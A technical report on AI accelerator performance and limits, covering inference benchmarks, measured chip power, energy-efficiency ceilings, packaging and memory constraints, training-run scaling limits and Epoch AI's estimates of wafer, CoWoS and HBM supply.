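MLPerf Inference measures the throughput of systems that keep their accuracy close to a reference, typically at least 99% of it. This stops companies from gaining speed by cutting precision until the answers get worse. MLCommons replaced or updated five of the 11 data centre tests for version 6.0, the April round, with help from Meta and Shopify (MLCommons, 2026). The two co-chairs of the group responsible work for Dell and AMD, which both sell AI hardware. A further round in September included the first results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and a system of 512 AMD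 MI355X chips, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026).

These results allow a rough estimate of utilisation in 2026. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of inference results, lists 58,582 tokens per second for eight B200s running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek V3. At two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters in use:

58,582 ÷ 8 chips × 74 billion operations ≈ 542 trillion operations per second per chip

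That is 6% of the B200's dense 4-bit peak. The true share is higher, because the calculation leaves out the prompts and the arithmetic done on stored context, but it is still far below 40%. The newer GB300 has a 4-bit peak two-thirds higher than the B200's but produced only 18% more tokens per chip, or about 4% of its own peak.

The same page shows how much a result can depend on the system around the chip. In a test of turning product listings into structured data, the cloud company Nebius scored 78 with eight B300s, and Dell scored 79 with eight of the older B200s. Nvidia scored 61 with four GB300s, 56% more per chip than Nebius got from nearly the same GPU. The entries also used different host processors and numbers of chips working together, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

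### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis started its own benchmark in 2025 because software changes too quickly for MLPerf's periodic rounds, and because companies can enter MLPerf with software built just for the test. SemiAnalysis runs the tests itself on more than 1,000 chips, mostly with public releases of open-source software, and repeats them when a configuration changes. According to its *About InferenceX*, each published result links to the script and logs, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run.

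An InferenceX result is a curve. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that serving more users at once raises a chip's total output but slows each user's responses. How two chips compare therefore depends on the speed each user is promised. In the invented example above, an H200 can serve 5 times as many users as an H100 at 40 tokens per second each. At 45 tokens per second, the H200 can serve 73 users and the H100 only 8, a ratio of about nine. At 50, the H100 can serve nobody. By choosing the speed, a seller can make an "up to" figure almost as large as they like, even if both chips do arithmetic equally fast.

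Large ratios of this kind are common in the results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia's chips were over 20 times as good as AMD's on the model Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, when both ran the open-source program SGLang. On another model, Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X beat even Nvidia's GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the curve, but it was running AMD's own program, ATOM, which hardly any AI lab uses in production, according to *AgentX*.

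These August tests used a new workload, AgentX, designed to resemble the work of coding agents. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions in which its own staff used the coding tool Claude Code. The benchmark replays the sessions' structure, including pauses and the launch of helper agents, but replaces the text. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so a server does much less work if it still has that history in memory.

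The B300 has about 50% more memory than the B200, an advantage that its arithmetic specifications do not show. Once the DeepSeek V4 Pro model is loaded, the B300 has room for about 43 million tokens of stored context, compared with 22 million on the B200. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the context the B300 needed was already in HBM. The figure for the B200 was only 73%, although it was running about half as many sessions, and it had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory. The B300 costs more, so its performance per dollar was similar.

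Software tuning changed some results within days. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Then engineers at Nvidia and the software company Inferact improved the open-source program vLLM, and the B200 pulled ahead. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Red Hat and other companies have used AgentX to guide more than 70 such changes to public software. One change to how SGLang schedules work raised output by 141%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

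Speed tests can also give high scores to broken software. One SGLang configuration stored context in the wrong places, and the model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a long text. After a fix, it found all 128. Quilici and colleagues point out that a throughput test alone would have scored the broken version as fast, and they check accuracy for every InferenceX result.

InferenceX now covers Vera Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño, but not Amazon's Trainium. It tests only models with public weights, so it can't measure how efficiently OpenAI or Anthropic serve their own models. The sessions it replays come from one firm, and Nvidia maintains the program that replays them. Nvidia and AMD both support the project. The code and logs are public, which limits how far any of these companies could bias the results unnoticed.

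### Measured power on eight platforms

Most of these results come from Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight platforms, including less common designs from Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. They used physical hardware where they could, since people using a company's online service can see little of what its chips are doing.

With a small Llama model and few simultaneous requests, Cerebras needed 23% as much time per token as an H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer and, like Groq, keeps the model in fast on-chip memory, which eases the memory bandwidth limit. But a Groq chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs hundreds of them. When Golden and colleagues modelled a model of that size, Groq offered one of the best trade-offs between speed and energy only if communication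 between chips took no time. With many simultaneous requests, the H100, MI300X, TPU v5e and SambaNova became competitive.

Golden and colleagues also recorded power while the chips ran the small Llama model. During prefill, all the platforms they measured drew 75% to 100% of their thermal design power. They differed more when generating text or idle:

| Platform | Idle power (% of thermal design power) | Power while generating text (%) |
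|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 20 | 50–60 |
| AMD MI300X | 20 | 80 |
| Intel Gaudi, first generation | 30 | 45–60 |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 40 | 75 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80 | 100 |

An H100 with a thermal design power of 700 watts would draw about 350 to 420 watts while generating text and 140 when idle. A Cerebras system saves little power when idle, so it used as little energy per token as a cluster of 32 H100s only when it was working at least 34% of the time.

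The comparison probably overstates the differences between platforms. The GPU readings come from the manufacturers' monitoring tools, but Golden and colleagues measured power for Cerebras and SambaNova at the units that supply the whole system, so cooling and other equipment may account for some of the idle power. They had no power readings for the TPU, and the study includes no Blackwell chips.

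They also tested whether better software could explain the speed gaps. Switching off the H100's main software optimisations made it up to 2.14 times slower, while 13 successive versions of Groq's software made no significant difference to its speed. They concluded that hardware was the main cause. Getting a Llama model to run on their Groq racks still took about a year and a half, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand ever worked.

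### The Inference Performance Index

Benchmarks cover only some chips and models, so they are hard to use for estimating the capacity of every accelerator in the world. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index avoids this problem because it is based on specifications, including arithmetic speed, memory, the speed of links between chips, and support for low precision.

The workload, agents with long stored contexts, has a large effect on the results. The GB300 achieves eight times the H200's result on the index, with only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed, 1.7 times the bandwidth and twice the memory. Several advantages probably compound. Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers halves both the memory a model takes up and the amount of data the chip has to read. The memory left for context then grows by a larger factor than total memory, as in the H200 example. Nvidia also links 72 GB300s closely enough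 to share one model, compared with eight H200s in a typical server. These advantages would matter less for short conversations with a small model.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales estimates to estimate that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so the average unit of it became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic work. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies had received but not possible errors in the index. The B300 and GB300, which share a design, supplied about 47% of the total capacity, so an error in that design's score would affect almost half of the total.

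If older chips with more mature software came closer to their predicted throughput than the GB300 did in Epoch AI's check on Kimi K3, the true growth would be below 4.6-fold. Another benchmark suggests the growth could be higher. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting set response times. Nvidia reports that the GB300 served up to 20 times as many as the H200. The GB300 has about twice the H200's thermal design power, so the index implies a per-megawatt ratio of only about four. But Nvidia's figure is a best case, for one model and one set of response times.

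Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If each year's additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will grow about 3.6-fold over the following year, down from 4.6-fold. Epoch AI also estimates a smaller gain from the next generation of chips, with Vera Rubin having about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per GPU. Koparkar reports a gain of more than tenfold between generations for agentic work, but that figure is per watt and comes from Nvidia's own first entry in a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints.

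## Engineering limits on energy, memory and package size

Engineers estimate how far future chips can improve by modeling the energy each operation needs, the amount of silicon that fits in one package, and the time data takes to travel between chips. These models give upper bounds, some of which shift by several orders of magnitude when one assumption changes.

### Where the energy goes

At its 16-bit peak, an H100 uses 700 watts to perform 989 trillion operations per second, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the arithmetic itself at about 0.15 picojoules. Moving one bit across the chip costs 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from memory costs about 5. These figures give a rough energy budget for an H100 running flat out:

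989 trillion operations per second × 0.15 picojoules ≈ 150 watts for arithmetic

3.35 trillion bytes per second × 8 bits × 5 picojoules ≈ 130 watts for reading memory

Most of the other 400 watts or so probably goes to control circuits and moving data within the chip. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise attributes most of a processor's energy use to moving data through caches, registers and wires, and only a tiny fraction to the arithmetic unit.

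Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one operation on it. Designers therefore try to use each number many times once the chip has fetched it. Published ratios vary widely because they refer to different memories. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Overton, 2026) gives a range of 130 to 23,000 times the energy per bit of an integer addition. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit read, but for ordinary memory and a 45-nanometre process many generations old. For HBM, *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 250 to 450 picojoules. If that is also for 64 bits, it comes to 4 to 7 picojoules per bit, so placing memory beside the logic die has already cut the energy per bit several-fold.

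### The limit for conventional chips

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS circuits, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy such a circuit could need for one 4-bit operation. Their model has two terms:

energy per operation = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

| Quantity | Range assumed at the limit | Today |
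|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | no estimate |
| Length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | about 240 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 20 to 200 | about 200 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | about 0.7 |

The lowest estimate of the energy per switch is based on thermodynamics. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times more to hold its state reliably. The lowest transistor count is based on a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch at any moment. The highest count allows for control circuits and other overhead.

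With the middle value of every range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and wires each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Shrinking transistors without shortening the wires would therefore at best halve the total. Ho and colleagues sampled the ranges at random and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation costs 16 times as much:

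4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule

The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is a factor of about five, so an improvement of 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible.

The estimate is optimistic about data movement because it counts only wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit and omits the energy used to read memory. It also excludes designs that could beat the limit, such as analogue and optical computing, and reversible circuits that recover their energy instead of losing it as heat. Nor does it cover computing inside the memory chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* compares 170 picojoules for one such in-memory design with 3,010 for a conventional server doing the same work.

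A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit price-performance too. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. If chips became much cheaper but no more efficient, electricity would make up most of the cost of computing.

### Is efficiency growing by 28% or 40% a year?

If efficiency grows 28% a year, it doubles about every 2.8 years, and chips would use up the 207-fold headroom around 2044. At 40% a year, it doubles about every 2.1 years, and chips would reach that limit around 2038.

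Epoch AI's estimates of how fast AI accelerators become more energy-efficient range from 26% to about 40% a year. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that energy efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 3.0 years across 43 accelerators, equivalent to growth of 26% a year. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips gives both 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which cannot both be right, since 2.7 years implies 29%. According to the overview, the B200 also does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, which works out at 32% a year.

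Dividing the dense peak rates of Nvidia's chips by their power ratings helps explain the disagreement. Nvidia has not listed Rubin's power rating, so the last row uses an unofficial range of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts from the reference site AgentWiki.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit (TFLOP/s per watt) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
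| GB200 | 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

From the P100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency grew by 38% to 41% a year. That rate includes a one-time sixfold jump in the first year, when Nvidia added tensor cores. Growth was 28% a year from the V100 to the H100. From the H100 to Rubin, it was only 5% to 12% a year at 16 bits, compared with 28% to 36% at 8 bits, where Nvidia concentrated its effort.

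The current data therefore support a rate near 28% at a fixed precision, and less for developers who still need 16 bits. The rate reaches 40% or more only if it includes gains from the introduction of tensor cores or the move to fewer bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is still 130 to 170 times below the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, and at 4 bits it is 240 to 310 times below.

### Why fewer bits help, and where that ends

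A simple multiplier uses one basic gate for each pair of bits from its two inputs, so a 4-bit multiplier needs 16 of these gates and an 8-bit one needs 64. Halving the number of bits cuts the multiplier to a quarter of its size. The registers and wires that feed it shrink only by half and use more energy than the multiplier, so throughput usually doubles instead of quadrupling. Overton adds that using fewer bits lets a chip fetch more parameters from memory per cycle and fit more into each network packet.

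Designers can get more than a doubling by giving up something else. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia used the same manufacturing process for the B200 and B300 but made the B300 faster at 4-bit arithmetic by replacing some higher-precision units with 4-bit ones.

Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. A 2-bit number can take only four values. Scaling overhead also takes up a larger share of the total as numbers shrink. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. A 2-bit version with the same scaling would take up 2.5 bits per number, a saving of 44% rather than 50%.

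Training at 4 bits already requires some use of higher precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its accuracy closely matched that of a model trained at 8 bits, though a small gap in the loss (the error that training minimises) appeared near the end. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several methods on models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that some layers had to stay at higher precision to recover the lost accuracy.

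Even a small share of higher-precision work can slow the newest chips substantially. Rubin performs 35 petaFLOPS at 4 bits but only 4 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. If a tenth of a model's operations must run at 16 bits and the rest run at 4, that tenth takes about half the running time, and the overall rate falls to about 20 petaFLOPS.

### Packages larger than the reticle limit

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) in one exposure. This is the reticle limit, and the H100's die nearly reaches it at 814 square millimetres. Designers who want more silicon have to join several dies in one package. They can test each die before joining them and discard the bad ones, whereas a single defect could ruin a larger die.

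TSMC now produces CoWoS packages with an area of 5.5 reticles (TSMC, 2026). It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and a 40-reticle system for 2029 that would cover nearly half a wafer. Earlier versions of the roadmap stopped at 9.5 reticles, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. Intel expects its competing technology, EMIB-T, to exceed 12 reticles by 2028.

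TSMC reports yields above 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Focus Taiwan reported a yield of roughly 90% for EMIB-T. Keeping yields high gets harder as packages grow. If TSMC attaches each part successfully 99.8% of the time, the yield is 98% for a package with 10 parts but 94% for one with 30. Each failure in the larger package can also waste up to 10 compute dies and 20 stacks of scarce memory.

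Larger packages also warp more, because silicon and the substrate beneath it expand by different amounts when heated. At the same curvature, the edges rise in proportion to the package's area, so a 14-reticle package would bow about 2.5 times as far as a 5.5-reticle one. A TSMC vice president explained in August 2026 that memory and substrate shortages add to the problem, because companies buy from more suppliers, whose materials bend and conduct heat differently. Testing also takes longer, because engineers have to check every die before assembly and then all the connections between them.

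Ten 800-square-millimetre dies with the H100's heat output per unit of area would give off about 7 kilowatts, ten times as much as one H100. Spreading the dies out helps only if the cooling system can remove all of that heat.

In March 2026 Nvidia showed a version of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with four compute dies of 800 square millimetres each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. That version would have needed a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that concerns about yield and cost had pushed the design towards two dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* also mentions the difficulty of cooling four dies and 16 memory stacks, and the technology site Wccftech mentions warping. All of these reports rely on unnamed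 sources or analysts.

According to Wccftech, Nvidia would put two packages of two dies on each board, which keeps the amount of silicon the same. But data moving between the packages would have to go off-chip, which takes 1 to 10 picojoules per bit, compared with 0.6 for sending a bit across a chip, according to Ho and colleagues. If an 8-reticle package was too large for 2027, a 14-reticle package in 2028 is an ambitious target.

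Round wafers also suit such large packages poorly. A fourteen-reticle package covers about 12,000 square millimetres, and four rectangles of that size do not fit two by two on a 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC is developing a version of the process, CoPoS, that uses rectangular panels. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) forecasts pilot production in mid-2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029.

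### Heat in a rack

Short copper links require GPUs to be packed closely together, which concentrates their heat. The table shows the number of GPUs in a rack multiplied by the power rating of each. It excludes other processors, switches and cooling, so a whole rack draws more. The first row is based on the assumption that a rack holds four servers of eight H100s, and the last on the assumption that Rubin Ultra draws as much power per package as Rubin.

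| Rack | GPU packages | Power per package | GPU power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers (Hopper) | 32 | 700 W | 22 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 1,200 W | 86 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1,400 W | 101 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800–2,300 W | 130–166 kW |
| Kyber, with two-die Rubin Ultra (planned) | 144 | 1,800–2,300 W | 259–331 kW |

With four-die packages, a Kyber rack might have needed twice as much, over 500 kilowatts for the GPUs alone.

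Nvidia's figure for a whole site is 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU and 180 kilowatts for each group of 72. This is surprisingly low, because Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%, which would leave only 1 kilowatt for the GPU itself. Either the overhead is much smaller than usual, or Nvidia assumes that the chips run well below their maximum power. Warmer coolant may be part of the explanation, since Nvidia rates the system for an inlet temperature of 45°C, at which operators need less refrigeration.

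Heat also limits speed within the chip. SemiAnalysis doubted that Rubin CPX, a related Nvidia design, could exceed 1 watt per square millimetre, and expected it to have trouble sustaining its peak rate. An H100 running at 700 watts produces 0.86 watts per square millimetre. If AgentWiki's figures are right, Rubin produces 1.1 to 1.4, although some of that heat comes from the memory stacks.

Wiring may be a more immediate obstacle than heat for Kyber. All the links between its GPUs run through one circuit board with 78 layers, because the alternative would require more than 20,000 cables. Signals in copper degrade as layers are added. SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that problems with this board had delayed the rack to 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but gave no details.

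### Memory grows more slowly than arithmetic

Epoch AI found in a 2023 study that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases about 20-fold in a decade, while bandwidth increases less than sixfold.

Memory on flagship AI chips has grown faster than the memory trend. Capacity grew 18-fold and bandwidth 26-fold in the ten years from the P100 to Rubin. Much of the gain came from adding and enlarging stacks, because memory cells have become hard to shrink. Each cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and a smaller capacitor holds less charge. Rubin has 288 gigabytes, the same capacity as the previous generation's B300.

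Memory bandwidth has recently kept up with 16-bit arithmetic but not with arithmetic at lower precision. At 16 bits, the H100 can do 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and Rubin can do 208. At 8 bits, the figure has risen from 590 on the H100 to about 910 on Rubin, and at 4 bits Rubin can do about 1,800. A developer who switches to fewer bits to gain speed is therefore more likely to be limited by memory bandwidth.

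### How large a training run can get

When a developer adds GPUs to finish a larger training run in the same time, each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. The piece can be pictured as a cube, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and data exchanged proportional to its surface area. Halving each side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so as the pieces shrink, the GPUs eventually spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

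In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) built a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run among any number of GPUs. For H100s in servers of eight, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, which they define as the start of a significant fall, when the run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4 from mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that training compute grows fivefold a year. If that growth continues, a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, 40 times the size of Grok 4, would come in late 2027.

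A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a result is ready for the next step. Faster links can carry more data at once, but the steps still have to happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks, each needing four matrix multiplications in sequence for every training step, and a delay of 9 microseconds for each:

1. One training step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
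2. Three months allow about 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees at most 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, so the model can have about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Adding more GPUs cannot raise this limit. It depends on the square of the number of tokens per step, so if the assumed number is off by a factor of three, the calculated limit is off by a factor of nine. The simulator also ignores hardware failures, which makes its results optimistic.

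The next table gives the point at which utilisation falls if hardware improves. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in a server or rack, and a sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| Hardware | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
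| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Neither improvement helps much without the other. Faster chips alone do not help either. The simulated limit for dense models is slightly lower for the H100 than for the older A100. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is 8.8 times as fast as the H100's, but its NVLink is only 3.3 times as fast. Nvidia has made up for part of this gap by linking 72 GPUs instead of eight.

Optical links are the most promising way to build larger NVLink groups. TSMC planned to start producing an optical engine that sits inside the chip package in 2026, and says it has twice the power efficiency and a tenth of the latency of optical modules plugged into a circuit board. TrendForce reports a fourfold gain in energy efficiency over copper. Rubin systems already use optics of this kind in an Ethernet switch, according to Hashrate Index, but SemiAnalysis does not expect an optical NVLink switch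 before Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

About half of the 9-microsecond total delay is the time a GPU needs to start and finish even a very small multiplication, and the rest is network latency. A tenfold cut in network latency would therefore reduce the total only to about 5 microseconds and raise the latency limit roughly threefold.

Larger batches could help far more than any of these changes. A batch is the set of tokens a model processes before it updates its parameters. Larger batches reduce the number of sequential training steps, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical size grows as training compute to the power of 1/6. If the exponent is instead 0.33, as the AI company DeepSeek reported, utilisation falls at 3 × 10³³ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

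*Power Lines* (2025) cites an earlier measurement by other researchers that falls between the two, with the critical size growing as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47. If developers increase tokens in proportion to the square root of compute, the critical size grows as compute to the power of about 0.24. For a run of 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical size of about 30 million tokens, well above the 4 million in the latency calculation. But the formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, and a run at the critical size needs about twice as many tokens as one with very small batches. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also questions a common indirect method of estimating the critical size, and the 1/6 is based partly on that method. The limit on training runs is therefore probably higher than 2 × 10²⁸, but nobody has tested batch sizes at that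 scale.

Money may run out before these engineering limits are reached. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

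## Counting wafers, packaging and memory

The supply of components caps how many accelerators designers can build in a year well before they reach those engineering limits. TSMC and the memory makers report revenue, but seldom how much of their output goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's component model estimates the components each company's chips used, then divides by estimated global production.

### From chips sold to components used

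The model covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI starts with its own estimates of chip sales, then adds chips that had used components but not yet brought in revenue. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, with $3.8 billion in raw materials and $8.8 billion each in unfinished and finished products. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this inventory to GPUs, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue, and divides by the estimated production cost per chip. It assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging, and so had used memory as well as logic.

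The count also includes chips blocked from export. After the US restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Google's and Amazon's accounts don't show unfinished chips, because outside partners hold them. Epoch AI instead projects the two companies' early-2026 volumes, and thinks this projection probably understates the components they used.

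The model then moves each component's use back from the date of sale by the lags described earlier, 10 weeks for logic and 8 for packaging and memory. Three formulas turn chips into components. For a chip with one logic die, they are:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of good dies × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

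All three divide by the packaging yield because a failed package wastes everything in it.

### 700,000 H200s, step by step

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. They make a useful example because Epoch AI publishes a production cost for the chip, $3,480. The yields below are round numbers within Epoch AI's ranges.

1. **Logic.** The die covers 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. If 65% work and 97% of packages succeed, one wafer gives about 38 finished chips, and 700,000 chips need 18,500 wafers.
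2. **Packaging.** The die and its six memory stacks, each 11 millimetres square, take up about 1,600 square millimetres. About 26 packages fit on a wafer and 25 succeed, so the chips need 28,000 packaging wafers.
3. **Memory.** Each chip has 141 gigabytes, or 145 after allowing for failed packages. At $14 per gigabyte, the total is $1.4 billion.

The $14 figure follows from the production cost. At Epoch AI's wafer prices of $17,500 for logic and $12,000 for packaging, those two steps cost about $940 per chip. If the board and other parts cost $500, about $2,040 is left for memory.

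| Component | Used by 700,000 H200s | Estimated supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nm) | 18,500 wafers | 3.8 million wafers | 0.5% |
| CoWoS packaging | 28,000 wafers | 645,000 wafers | 4% |
| HBM | $1.4 billion | $35 billion | 4% |

The same chips took up about eight times as large a share of packaging and memory as of logic. Uncertainty about yield hardly matters, since the logic share would be only 0.6% even if half the dies failed.

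### Estimating what the factories made

To count logic wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, which implies about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000. Epoch AI's counts were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's throughout 2025, possibly because Epoch AI uses one price for every customer and quarter.

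An error in the assumed wafer price changes the estimated wafer count more as revenue grows. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 provided 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call. Total revenue was $46.7 billion. If wafers still made up about 85% of that, as in late 2025, N3 brought in $13.1 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. That is 655,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or 595,000 at $22,000.

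For CoWoS, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity, which are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. Using the midpoint of each range gives an estimated average of about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025.

For HBM, the model estimates total market revenue by dividing a supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, then checks the annual totals against Micron's figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly ones because suppliers don't report HBM revenue consistently.

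Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates the combined uncertainty by running the calculation 10,000 times. Each run picks a value for every uncertain input from its plausible range, with values near the best guess more likely. The middle 90% of the results form the published interval. In its headline analysis for 2025, Epoch AI picks each input independently, so the interval may be too narrow if errors tend to occur together, for example if it has overestimated yields for every chip.

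Epoch AI's results agree well with other estimates. It calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, with Epoch AI calculating 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000, but the bank's figure includes all the wafers made for Broadcom, which has other customers. Analysts may rely on the same supply-chain contacts, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate.

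### What was scarce in 2025

The four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI's headline analysis. Epoch AI's quarterly model gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Part of the difference comes from the headline analysis using a longer lag for logic, 16 weeks. It therefore divides by output from an earlier period, which was smaller (3.2 to 3.5 million wafers instead of 3.8 million).

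This pattern suggests that packaging and memory limited production. A designer that needed more logic could outbid phone makers for it, but had no similar source of extra packaging or HBM. The quarterly figures also show the constraint shifting from packaging towards memory. The four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, then 83% to 86% after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, as Nvidia moved to Blackwell chips with more memory and US export controls cut Chinese purchases.

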